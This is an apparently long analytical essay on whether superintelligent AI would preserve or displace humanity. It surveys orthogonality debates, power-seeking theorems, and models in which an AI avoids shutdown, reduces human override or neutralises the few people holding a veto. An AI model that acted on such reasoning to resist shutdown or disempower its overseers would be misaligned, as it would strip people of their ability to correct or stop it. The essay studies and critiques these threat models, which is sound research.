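The 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* restates Land's case but gives up several claims that critics found easy to attack. It accepts that a machine could understand human morality perfectly without caring about it, that no argument can compel every possible mind to agree, and that an extremely intelligent paperclip maker could exist. But it denies what it calls empirical orthogonality, the claim that simple, arbitrary goals are still a plausible result once real systems have gone through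 training, self-modification and competition.

One reason is that keeping a fixed goal takes continual work. Suppose a machine's goal is to make paperclips, and it keeps improving its understanding of physics. "Paperclip" is a human-scale concept, precise enough for everyday use, but a machine that rearranges matter across a solar system has to keep translating between this concept and its latest account of what the world is made of. It also has to keep pursuing that goal after working out that the goal was an accident of its training, and to reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. Meanwhile, it has to defend itself against rivals without these burdens. The author claims only that the extra work could make it lose in a hard enough contest.

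The author also argues that intelligence is a special kind of adaptation because, unlike a claw, it is useful across many ways of life. A species or machine that can improve its own intelligence can therefore keep finding new ways to compete, while one that only copies itself will eventually meet a better competitor.

The essay cites humans as weak evidence for this argument. An urge to explore the next valley seems to have grown into an interest in mapping radiation from the early universe, and a desire for status has somehow led to rockets and abstract mathematics. Critics may reply that a rocket is just an expensive way to show off. The essay counts this as support, because a narrow urge has then turned into something much broader in a more intelligent animal. But people who build rockets still want food, sex and status, so humans are at least as good an example of old goals surviving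 alongside new ones.

A more serious difficulty, which the author calls the real crux, is that a machine with a simple goal may need to win only once. It could quickly become powerful, disable every rival and then make paperclips without further competition. The author replies that keeping this position would be extremely demanding. The machine would always need intelligence to watch for new threats, repair itself, control its own descendants and prepare for dangers it could not fully predict. The author also thinks a mind able to conquer the world would probably notice that its goal was a by-product of training.

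This reply shows that the winner would have to keep thinking, but not that it would stop wanting paperclips. It could use whatever resources it needed for security and put the rest into paperclips. It could keep backup copies of its original goal and check itself against them. It might also know that its goal came from training and see no reason to care, just as people who know that evolution gave them their love for their children do not usually love them less.

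The author writes that "no love for humans follows" from the essay's argument, and in the discussion below the essay denies having argued that peaceful coexistence is likely. The author even expects most of the near-term danger to come from less reflective systems, such as a crude optimiser with access to automated laboratories, hacking tools and money. If the argument is right, a superintelligent machine would pursue intelligence rather than paperclips, but people would be in much the same position, because they would occupy land that the machine wanted to use for thinking.

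### What competition can and cannot select

A system can pursue intelligence as hard as its rivals do without valuing it for its own sake. Suppose two machines are in a long contest, one with intelligence as its final goal and the other with paperclips. The second calculates that it will get the most paperclips by winning first and making them afterwards. Until the contest ends, both put all their resources into research, defence and better hardware. Competition acts on what the machines do, so it cannot favour either one while they behave the same way.

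*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* answers this objection by arguing that a contest also tests whether a system's motives remain stable when the system reflects on itself and its picture of the world changes. Any advantage for the intelligence seeker would then have to come from the effort other systems spend translating their goals into the new picture. Nobody has measured that effort, and it could be tiny, since the paperclip maker needs a precise definition of a paperclip only when it starts making them. The intelligence seeker also has to translate its goal. It has to decide what counts as intelligence, over which tasks and by whose measure, and its first answer may look crude after it has learned more.

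It is also doubtful that contests always favour intelligence. One reader of the essay pointed to ants, which are very successful because they fit their surroundings closely. Small programs that copied themselves using few resources and adopted useful tricks from one another might overwhelm a few highly intelligent machines. The author answered that ants are not competing with humans to control the future, and that humans could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt. This answer is fair for ants but less so for the programs, which could change much faster than insects do.

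The author lists several findings that would count against the essay's thesis. These include models that keep their exact training goals even after their understanding of the world has changed greatly, and agents with narrow goals that regularly beat intelligence seekers in complex environments. Testing for these findings could resolve much of the question, but it would require systems that redesign themselves over long periods. One reader who found the thesis plausible still had trouble making it concrete enough to bet on.

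Decision theory does not support Land's argument. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. One condition is that preferences must not run in a circle. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea would pay a penny for each swap and end up with the drink they started with, three pence poorer. An agent that thinks more clearly has reason to get rid of such circles, but the theorem does not restrict which outcomes it values most. Its preferences can be consistent whether it most wants paperclips, intelligence or the survival of *Homo sapiens*. Armstrong makes the related point that AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, could be superintelligent with essentially any goal.

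Predicting who will win also does not show that they ought to win. Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a deliberately hostile critique by a philosopher who calls himself a rationalist, accuses Land of turning natural selection into a theory of justification, so that whatever survives is taken to deserve survival. The philosopher replies that winning is an outcome, whereas being right means meeting standards that other people can check. For example, a false proof is still false even if a swindler wins something by getting away with it.

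The same attack cites Jack London's novel *The Sea-Wolf*. Its captain, Wolf Larsen, has educated himself and lectures his victims on the struggle for survival, but he goes blind and dies. His brother, Death Larsen, can barely read and gets by on bribery, sabotage and cruelty. The example also counts against the prediction, since the more thoughtful brother loses. Triple Ampersand also argues that selection depends on surroundings that people partly build. Different laws favour different firms in a market, so a winner may owe its success to the rules it competed under, and that success may show little about which kinds of mind must prevail.

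Land could retreat to predicting only that those who refuse to maximise intelligence will lose, whether or not they should. That would give humans a reason to worry about the outcome but not to want it, particularly if they are among the losers.

### Goals that are neither independent nor convergent

Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the orthogonal axes of a graph. Land replaces this with a diagonal, on which minds move towards one goal as they become more intelligent. Taylor rejects both pictures in favour of her obliqueness thesis. She expects goals to change as intelligence grows, without all minds ending up with the same goal.

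Taylor first argues that an agent's preferences are not completely independent of its intelligence, because intelligence helps make them consistent. In a complicated world, working out a fully consistent set of preferences takes an enormous amount of computation, so a simple agent will usually have muddled ones. A more intelligent agent can find and remove more of the contradictions. Taylor adds that many different sets of preferences can be consistent, which is also why she disagrees with Land.

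Taylor's model for this is logical induction, a procedure for estimating how likely mathematical statements are before anyone has proved them. It runs a betting market in which simple programs trade on the statements, and each new proof settles some of the bets. Over time the estimates become more consistent with one another. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the starting assumptions, and for these the procedure could settle on any of a range of probabilities, though it still adjusts them to agree with its other estimates. Taylor thinks values may behave like the estimates for such statements, with reasoning influencing them but not determining where they end up.

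Taylor also argues that an agent's goals are expressed in terms of what it thinks exists. If physics shows that the things a goal refers to do not exist, at least not in the form the agent imagined, the agent needs some way to carry the goal over to its new understanding of the world. Someone who cares about preserving "the same person" may have to decide whether this means the same atoms, the same pattern or something else. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for doing this. The 2026 essay builds on her argument and adds the claim that these changes in goals lead towards more intelligence.

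Taylor's position seems the most plausible of the three, though its importance depends on how large the changes are. Removing contradictions could make a machine's concern for people more orderly without making it stronger or weaker. Taylor has guessed that goals and intelligence are only about three degrees away from Land's diagonal, but she calls this very rough and says it is unclear what the number measures. Even a small departure from the diagonal would refute the claim that every sufficiently intelligent machine must end up with the same attitude to humans.

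Taylor thinks that a paperclip maker and a friendly AI, one whose values people would endorse after long reflection, would agree on what to do for most of the next million years. Both would turn much of the Earth into computing hardware, collect far more of the sun's energy and convert living things into simulations or tiny machines. They would disagree mainly about what to do with the results in the distant future.

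In that scenario, individual people might continue as simulations, but a well-meaning machine would have ended *Homo sapiens* as a biological species. The prediction assumes that the friendly AI's values would favour uploading people over leaving them in their bodies. If people on reflection wanted to keep a living species and a habitable planet, a machine that shared their values would treat the Earth differently from the paperclip maker from the start.

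### What an intelligence maximiser would do with people

Suppose Land is right and some machine has intelligence as its final goal. How it would treat people depends on what it counts as intelligence and whose intelligence it tries to increase.

It might want to maximise its own ability to solve problems. Legg and Hutter's formula gives this goal an exact form:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ

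Here π is the rule by which the agent chooses an action given everything it has seen so far. Each μ is an environment that a computer program could simulate, such as a maze, a game of chess or a stock market. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, so 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight than complicated ones. The sum, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence.

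In a toy example with two environments, whose shortest programs are 3 and 5 bits long, the weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second scores 0.1 + 0.0125, or 0.1125. The real sum has infinitely many terms, and nobody can calculate it exactly because no general method exists for finding the shortest program.

The formula sums over every environment the agent could be placed in, and nothing in it refers to people or to the planet the agent occupies. People might at first be useful to the agent as engineers and suppliers of electricity. Once it no longer needed them, it would have the same reasons to take their resources as any other system indifferent to them, since more hardware would let it handle more difficult environments.

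But the formula has a maximum score, because its weights add up to a finite total. If a machine already did as well as possible in environments carrying 99.9% of that total, mastering all the others could add no more than the remaining 0.1%. A machine with no other goal would still take the Earth to get it, but one with even a weak preference for human survival might give up so small a gain. Such a preference could therefore protect people much better than it would with a machine whose goal had no maximum.

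The measure also depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, because the language affects the length of the shortest program. A suitable choice could give nearly all the weight to an environment in which the agent already does well. An agent that could redefine its goal in this way would need no extra land. But an agent that cared about the original measure would not redefine it, for the same reason that a paperclip maker would not redefine dust as paperclips.

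The machine's final goal might instead be knowledge. Laurent Orseau, a computer scientist, described such agents in 2011, and in 2013 he, Tor Lattimore and Hutter developed the idea for environments that involve chance. Their agent receives no reward from outside. It begins with many hypotheses about how the world works, gives each a probability, and chooses the actions it expects to change those probabilities the most.

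If the knowledge-seeking agent described by Orseau and his colleagues considers four equally likely explanations of how a disease spreads, an observation that rules out three of them gives it two bits of information. A fair coin toss gives it none if all four explanations predict the same odds, so the agent does not keep watching coin tosses. Orseau and his colleagues also proved that the agent avoids traps, meaning irreversible situations in which it could learn nothing more.

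Such an agent would have some reason to keep people, because it could learn a great deal from human brains and societies. But this would not protect people from harmful experiments. Starving a city might teach the agent more than watching it live in peace. The result about traps concerns the agent's ability to go on learning, so the extinction of a species it had finished studying would not count as a trap. The agent would also want telescopes and particle colliders, and the space to build them.

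A third possible goal is to maximise the total intelligence in the world, with human intelligence counting directly towards that total. While humans were the most resource-efficient source of additional intelligence, a machine with this goal might feed and educate them better than any government has. Once hardware became more efficient, the machine would start replacing them. If the resources that support one person could run a program twice as capable, every replacement would raise the total, and the machine would continue until it had replaced everyone.

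The outcome would also depend on how the machine combined the intelligence of different agents, because Legg and Hutter's formula measures only one agent at a time. If it maximised the sum, it might cover the planet with copies of a fairly simple program and never build a superintelligence. If it maximised the average, it could raise the figure by removing anyone below it. If it counted only the most intelligent mind, ordinary people would contribute nothing. The machine would preserve the human species for its own sake only if its goal included variety among minds as a separate value, which "more intelligence" does not.

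These goals lead to different behaviour, but under each of them people matter only for what they contribute, and something else could eventually contribute the same using fewer resources. Conflict is still not strictly necessary, because a machine might reach a level at which further gains were negligible, or find plenty of resources in places that people did not need.

### Whether a curious AI would keep humans

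When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he argued that the safest course would be to build an AI that was as curious as possible and tried to understand the universe. He expected it to favour humanity because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without. He has also compared humanity's position to that of chimpanzees, which humans could wipe out but are glad to have around.

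Under this argument, a knowledge-seeking agent does have a real reason to keep people alive. People are complicated, they keep inventing things, and old records cannot fully predict what they will do next. If the agent destroyed them before it understood them, it would lose information it could never recover. For such an agent, this is probably a better reason than any appeal to people's rights.

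But a machine could be curious about humanity without needing eight billion humans. It might need only a complete record of human history, a store of genomes and some detailed simulations. If it needed living people, a few thousand might be enough, kept in conditions that suited its research. That might preserve the species, but not most of the people alive at the time. The chimpanzee comparison is not very encouraging either, since people find chimpanzees fascinating and the species is endangered.

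People would also have to be more interesting than whatever else the machine could do with their resources. A planet with humans may well be more interesting than a bare rock, but a machine able to design new forms of life would have other options. Even if humans were the most interesting option at first, they could become less so as the machine learned about them. Curiosity would reliably protect people only if the machine valued their continuing to live as they choose, which requires concern for them as well as a desire to know about them.

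### Whether people should accept replacement

Some people think that replacing humans with greater intelligence would be no loss, or a loss worth accepting. Land dismisses ordinary human concerns as "monkey business" and regards any movement towards greater intelligence as good in itself. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* takes a more moderate position. Its author grants that current human values are fragile, but doubts that only the human brain could lead the universe towards understanding and beauty, and argues that a future in which humans are no longer central could still have value.

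Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training machines through reward), argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that machines more intelligent than people are likely to become the leading power on Earth, and that people should prepare for this rather than resist it. He sees such machines as a continuation of humanity's achievements, and asks why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient.

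The philosopher Bernard Williams gives one of the best-known replies, although he was writing about animals and aliens. In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, he imagines that fair-minded and far-sighted aliens arrive on Earth, study human history and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are removed. If some people accepted this reasoning and helped the aliens, Williams thinks it would be quite proper to ask them which side they were on. He argues that humans who give special weight to humanity are not claiming that it matters most to the universe. He thinks the universe has no point of view from which anything matters, so people have to judge from a human one.

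Critics object that a racist could also ask which side someone is on. Williams tries to separate the cases by saying that being of a certain race does not by itself look like a reason for treating someone better, so racists usually have to invent further reasons, whereas people openly and constantly treat being human as a reason in itself. This describes how people think, but it is less clear that it justifies them. Even so, it leaves Land having to explain why intelligence should matter more than everything else that people value. A mind could score highly on Legg and Hutter's measure without enjoying anything, caring about anyone or having any experiences at all.

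Johann Frick reaches a similar conclusion without relying on loyalty. In his 2017 article *On the Survival of Humanity*, he argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that this gives people a reason to ensure its survival beyond any concern for how well future individuals' lives would go. A better replacement does not simply cancel the loss of something with this kind of value. Someone who loves an old building may accept that a new one would be more useful and still have good reason not to knock it down. Frick's argument would not require people to put the survival of the species above everything else.

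How replacement happened would also matter. If people freely chose to have fewer children over several centuries and left the Earth to machines they admired, nobody would have been killed or forced out. A machine that took farmland while people were still living on it would be acting without their consent, however intelligent it was. Someone could therefore accept the willing handover Sutton hopes for and still resist the outcome Land predicts, in which the more intelligent side wins.

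## Theorems on whether most goals favour gaining power

Power plausibly helps with almost any goal, but a few examples cannot show how many goals this is true of. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in many simple environments, keeping options open is the best course for most of the goals an agent could have. Some critics had objected that only people who project human instincts onto machines would expect machines to seek power. The theorems assume no such instincts, and the tendency follows from the layout of the environment.

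### States, rewards and power

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. The agent is in one of a finite number of states, and each action takes it to a next state, either with certainty or with fixed probabilities. A reward function R assigns each state a number, which the agent receives as a reward at each step it spends there. A discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now.

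A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It is optimal if no other policy earns more discounted reward. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents, so their agents never make mistakes.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V*(s, γ) be the most discounted reward an agent with reward function R can expect if it starts in state s. Then:

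POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by their probability. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change the reward for being there. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The result is roughly the reward per step that an agent could get from s, averaged over its possible goals.

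For example, suppose a robot stands in front of two doors. The left door opens onto a hallway with one room, where the robot shuts down. The right door opens onto a hallway with three rooms, each containing a different task. The robot stays forever in whichever room it enters. Every room and hallway has a reward between 0 and 1, picked independently and uniformly at random.

From the left hallway the robot can reach only one room, whose reward is 1/2 on average, so the hallway's POWER is 1/2. From the right hallway it can choose the best of three rooms. The highest of three such random numbers is 3/4 on average, so this hallway's POWER is 3/4.

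If the robot is patient enough to ignore the hallways, it heads for the room with the highest reward. Each of the four rooms is equally likely to have it, so the right-hand door is best in three cases out of four. With γ = 0, only the reward in the next state, a hallway, would count, and each door would be best half the time.

### What "most reward functions" means

The figure of three in four depends on how the rewards were picked. To avoid this dependence, Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its permutations, which assign the same numbers to the states in a different order.

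Suppose the rewards of the four rooms are 10, 3, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to arrange them. The 10 is in the shutdown room in six arrangements and in a task room in the other 18, so a patient robot would prefer the right door by 18 votes to 6. When Turner and colleagues say that something holds for "most" reward functions, they mean that it never loses a vote like this, whatever numbers one starts with. In symbols, f(D) ≥most g(D) means that for every D:

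number of permutations D′ of D with f(D′) > g(D′) ≥ number with f(D′) < g(D′)

Here D is a probability distribution over reward functions, and it may put all its probability on one of them. A tie satisfies the definition, so "most" can mean exactly half.

### The two main results

Both results compare sets of options. Each policy has a record of how often the agent would visit each state, with later visits counting for less. F(s) is the set of these records for an agent starting in s. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if swapping some pairs of states turns every record in F(s′) into one in F(s). In the example, if we swap the two hallways, and swap the shutdown room with one of the task rooms, everything the robot can do from the left hallway becomes something it can do from the right one.

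One result is that states with more options tend to have more power:

If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ).

The other is that actions which keep more options open tend to be optimal. Let P(s, a, γ) be the probability that action a is optimal in state s:

If the records available after a contain a copy of those available after a′, then P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ).

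This requires that the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking those actions or equivalent ones. Both results hold for every discount rate.

The idea of the proof is to start with any set of rewards that makes the left door better, then swap the rewards of the left hallway and its room with those of the right hallway and one of its rooms. The right door is now better. Different sets of rewards remain different after the swap, so each set that favours the left door has its own matching set that favours the right.

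Turner and colleagues prove a related theorem for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run, and apply it to the video game Pac-Man. Being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although most of them are nothing like the game's score.

However, seeking power is not always optimal. In one example, one route leaves three end states open and another leaves only two of them. The first leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is optimal for only a third of goals because it is a detour for the rest.

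An agent can also gain power just by learning more about its environment, without taking anything from anyone. In another example, an agent can reach five end states but does not know the way to two of them. With rewards between 0 and 1 as before, the best of the three it knows how to reach has an expected reward of 3/4. Once it learns the way to the other two, the expected reward of the best rises to 5/6.

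The theorems assume a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, and an agent that always acts optimally. Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimal behaviour and shows that similar tendencies appear in many kinds of decision-maker, as long as changing the decision-maker's goal can change what it chooses. This result is much more general, but "most" still refers to a count of possible goals.

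### The Dreamland objection

If someone builds eight more rooms on the left hallway, there are nine ways to be shut down and still only three tasks. If the twelve rewards are independent as before, the left door is best in nine cases out of twelve, so the robot now usually chooses shutdown instead of avoiding it.

Thorstad bases an objection on this reversal. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around but never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either agents would go, in which case people could remove the danger by telling them about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would realise that Dreamland's states were all much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy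 with the second answer, but points out that accepting it means giving up the counting argument that made shutdown look unattractive.

The objection shows that the result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If the nine shutdown rooms always have the same reward, they count as one room, and the left door is again best in only one case out of four. But the same could be true of the task rooms. Applying the theorem to a real machine requires knowing how many outcomes differ in ways that are likely to affect how well its goals are met. A running machine probably has many more such outcomes than one that is shut down, which is a reason to expect it to avoid shutdown, but this reason depends on facts about machines and their goals that are not part of the theorem.

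### Avoiding shutdown and disempowering people

Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown differs from disempowering humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on the strongest of the three claims he distinguishes, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower people permanently. A tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why people could not easily stop such an agent, but it does not show that the agent would try to disempower them in the first place.

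In the theorems, "power" means being well placed to achieve one's own goals, and an agent could want such power to benefit humanity or save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". But they write that they do not yet formally understand when, or why, seeking power would disempower others.

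The theorems are still relevant to the danger, because a machine that resists being switched off takes away one of people's main protections if its goals turn out to be bad.

### Possible goals and actual agents

Thorstad's remaining objection is that we can learn little about what an agent will do by counting its possible goals. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the values would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one.

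Adding more crimes does not change this. Suppose he could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these values to the four actions, 18 make a crime the best option, just as 18 arrangements favoured the right door. Yet nobody would conclude that he is 75% likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing and moral learning did not produce his values by a random draw from the 24 arrangements.

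Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Whether a trained system seeks power therefore depends on which goals training produces, and their model does not include training.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to account for the effect of training in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that runs to the end may have learned the goal of getting the coin or just the goal of reaching the end. Both goals fit its training,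 but they lead to different behaviour when the coin is moved.

The agent then enters a new state where it can either shut down or carry on. Suppose shutdown is best under some training-compatible goal. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep revisiting makes carrying on better, because the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly. If neither state appeared in training, the swapped goal fits the training equally well. With n suitable states to swap with, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which means at least 75% with three such states and at least 99% with 99.

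For a state to be suitable, the agent must be patient enough for its discounted visits there to add up to more than one. If it arrives on its third step and then stays, γ has to be above about 0.62. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that:

- the agent learns a goal, which training picks at random from the compatible set, with every goal equally likely;
- the numbers of states and actions are finite, and no reward is negative;
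- the agent cannot reach any of its training states from the new one.

The ban on negative rewards matters because an agent that expected only penalties could have good reason to shut down. The agent also receives the shutdown state's reward only once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model it keeps receiving that reward after shutting down.

The most doubtful assumption is that training picks a compatible goal at random. Since the agent can no longer reach any state it saw in training, its training places no limits on the rewards of the states ahead. But learning systems usually carry patterns over to new situations. The CoinRun agent that ignores the coin and runs to the end has done this, though with the wrong pattern. A system that had learned to stop when asked might carry that over too. The theorem therefore shows that good behaviour in training does not guarantee that an agent will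 accept shutdown later, but its fraction does not predict what real systems will do.

### Gallow's three biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests instrumental convergence differently, using decision theory. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown. A number measures how well each possible world would satisfy her. Gallow assumes that these numbers are random and independent of one another, and that they are distributed symmetrically around an average that is the same for every world. Sia chooses the option with the highest expected value.

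Gallow counts an option as favoured if Sia is more likely to choose it than she would be by picking at random. This is a weak requirement, since with ten options any probability above 10% meets it. In a single choice between two options, neither is favoured. In more complicated cases, Gallow finds three biases.

One bias is towards options that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average over its possible outcomes, and averages are seldom extreme, so the best of several options is more likely to be a fairly certain one. To derive this bias, Gallow adds the assumption that the numbers representing Sia's desires follow the same bell curve for every world. The effect can be small. In one illustration with three options, their probabilities of being the best are 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow also proves that if Sia's desires can depend on which option she chose, each of n options has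 a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1), which is 25% for three options.

Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that would make her choose a. Keeping them gives her two possible outcomes, and changing them gives her one. If the values of the three outcomes come from the same distribution, she will keep her desires two times out of three.

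*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. It argues that an agent that changes its goal is not failing to take a means to its goal, because by then the old goal is no longer its goal. But in Gallow's example, Sia chooses before the change, using the desires she still has, so the objection seems weaker there.

The last bias is towards options that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia sees a different prize each day and can either take it, ending the game, or wait for the next one. If there are five prizes whose values are independent and identically distributed, the first is the best only one time in five, so she usually waits.

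This is close to the result of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow shows that it is not a bias towards staying alive. In another game, Sia can choose a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. With random desires, she will often play, because playing makes further choices possible even though it does not guarantee them.

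Removing humans could also leave Sia with fewer choices, because other agents create situations that call for decisions. Killing everyone might not leave less to chance either, because the outcome could depend on how people fought back. Even if extermination were slightly favoured, it might still be very unlikely. Gallow compares this with asking someone to pick a number up to a billion. They are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

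Gallow concludes that these biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. But the assumption that values are independent is as doubtful here as in the robot example. An agent that wants paperclips will value all worlds full of paperclips highly, and steel and factories would help it reach many of them. Goals with this kind of pattern could make resources more useful than random desires do, and could also make people more useful if the pattern involved people.

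### When power can be ranked

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) thinks that the sceptics have found gaps in the arguments, but that power is still a convergent instrumental goal in some sense. He replaces the endless stream of rewards with a finite decision tree, in which choices and chance events lead to a final outcome. The agent maximises expected utility and may value the outcomes in any way. To represent ignorance about its goals, Tarsney assumes that swapping the values of two outcomes never makes a set of values more or less likely, and that no set of values is ruled out in advance.

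He finds that several definitions of power pick out convergent goals, to different degrees. But it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. Suppose a machine can take control of either a port or a power station. Which one gives it more power depends on whether its goal requires shipping or electricity. In cases like this, knowing that power is useful does not help predict which one the machine will choose.

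Instrumental convergence is a better predictor of behaviour when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. If one option would let the agent bring about any outcome it liked, no other option could lead to a better outcome, whatever its goal. Instrumental convergence is therefore most useful for predicting the behaviour of the systems that would be most dangerous, and less useful for systems choosing between limited kinds of influence. Tarsney does not claim that the most dangerous systems would be catastrophic. That would depend on what they did with the power, and on whether people could train the tendency to seek it out of them.

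### Human override as a cost

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) avoids counting goals. People who can switch off a machine or change its goal have a veto over what it does. Suppose a machine will complete work worth 100 units unless someone stops it, in which case it will achieve nothing. If the chance of being stopped is 5%, the expected value of its work is 95 units. Reducing that chance to 1% would add four units, whether the units are paperclips, proofs or cured patients.

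Clark's argument applies to a capable agent that treats its goal as settled. It also assumes that the goal does not depend on the survival and welfare of the people with the veto, and that the agent sees no benefit in being corrected, whether about the goal or about mistakes in pursuing it. Under these conditions, other things equal, a lower chance of human override always helps the agent achieve its goal.

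This gives the agent a reason to reduce the chance of a veto, but killing people is only one way to do that. It could also comply so that nobody wants to stop it, make itself indispensable, or influence the people in charge. A machine whose goal was human welfare could not achieve it by destroying humanity, but it might still neutralise the few people able to overrule it. If the goal was to maximise the sum of everyone's welfare, and 100 people out of eight billion held the veto, the complete loss of their welfare would reduce the total by one part in 80 million.

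Clark calculates when this loss would be large enough to deter the machine. Under a simplifying assumption about the relative sizes of the goal and human welfare, the share of people holding the veto must be at least as large as the share of the goal that the machine would recover by capturing the veto. If capturing it would recover 1% of the goal, at least 80 million people would have to hold the veto. Clark acknowledges that the assumption is stipulated without evidence.

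Gallow's results do not refute the argument, because it does not rely on random goals. But it relies heavily on the agent seeing no value in correction. An agent that thought it might have misunderstood its goal, or might make a serious mistake, would have a reason to keep people able to stop it. Clark accepts this, and also accepts that the number of systems with settled goals is disputed. Unless we know how large the benefit of avoiding a veto is, the argument yields "an incentive, not a prediction". Where it applies, it suggests disempowerment rather than extinction.

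### Keeping options open and keeping a species

None of these results could show that conflict is necessary. Gallow proves that whenever two options have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each of them. Some goals will always be best served by leaving people alone or shutting down. Even if most goals favour gaining power, the exceptions may include the goals that designers try to instil.

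A preference for keeping options open could even protect a species for a while. Turner and colleagues discuss a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Their theorem suggests that the robot will tend not to break the vase immediately, because it cannot undo the damage and would have fewer options afterwards. Extinction is also irreversible, so an agent that did not yet know what it would need might keep humans alive for the same reason.

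But an agent that keeps an option open may not choose it. Suppose an agent could arrange the Earth's matter in a hundred ways, only one of which included living people. If the values it gave to these arrangements were independent and came from the same distribution, it would have a one in a hundred chance of preferring the one with people. This is the nearest the theorems come to predicting extinction. Like the robot example, it assumes that these hundred arrangements are the right ones to count and that the agent's values are random. An agent that valued human survival even moderately for its own sake would not fit these assumptions.

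The models also leave out competition for resources, which is what would bring a machine into conflict with a species. No one else needs the robot's three rooms. Whether a machine gaining options leaves people with fewer depends on how much land and energy there is, how much each side uses and how quickly supplies recover. Benson-Tilsen and Soares include resources in their model, and ecologists have long studied what happens when two populations depend on the same supply.

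## Models of two populations sharing limited resources

Computer scientists, ecologists and economists have written models in which two populations draw on the same limited resources. In some of these models, one population dies out even though nobody is trying to gain power.

### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a person who relies on a robot to improve the world. The person cares about several features of the world, which they call attributes, but the robot's objective mentions only some of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources. A state of the world, s, is possible only if

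C(s) ≤ 0

where C goes up whenever any attribute goes up. Each attribute also has a minimum. More of any attribute is always better for the person, and more of any mentioned attribute always raises the robot's score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot keeps raising its score until the world settles into one state, every attribute omitted from the score ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could still raise its score by slightly reducing an omitted attribute and spending the freed resources on an included one.

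Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they tell the system to maximise only revenue and quality. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. In a simplified case, suppose each quantity starts at 5 and none can fall below zero, so the total is 20. A system that weighs revenue and quality equally will finish with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, a total of about 14.1. In the version that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot, the total rises before it falls.

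Reaching a minimum is not always a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable and the gains elsewhere may be large. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also work out when the person is certain to lose. Pick any level of welfare, however low. The robot will eventually leave the person below it if:

- an omitted attribute can fall far enough before it reaches its minimum;
- the states that are both possible and at least that good form a compact set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the chosen level.

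Diminishing returns are usually what makes the set compact. The set is compact if the benefit per unit of resources falls towards zero as an attribute grows, benefits and resource use are each sums of separate terms for each attribute, and each unit increase in an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources.

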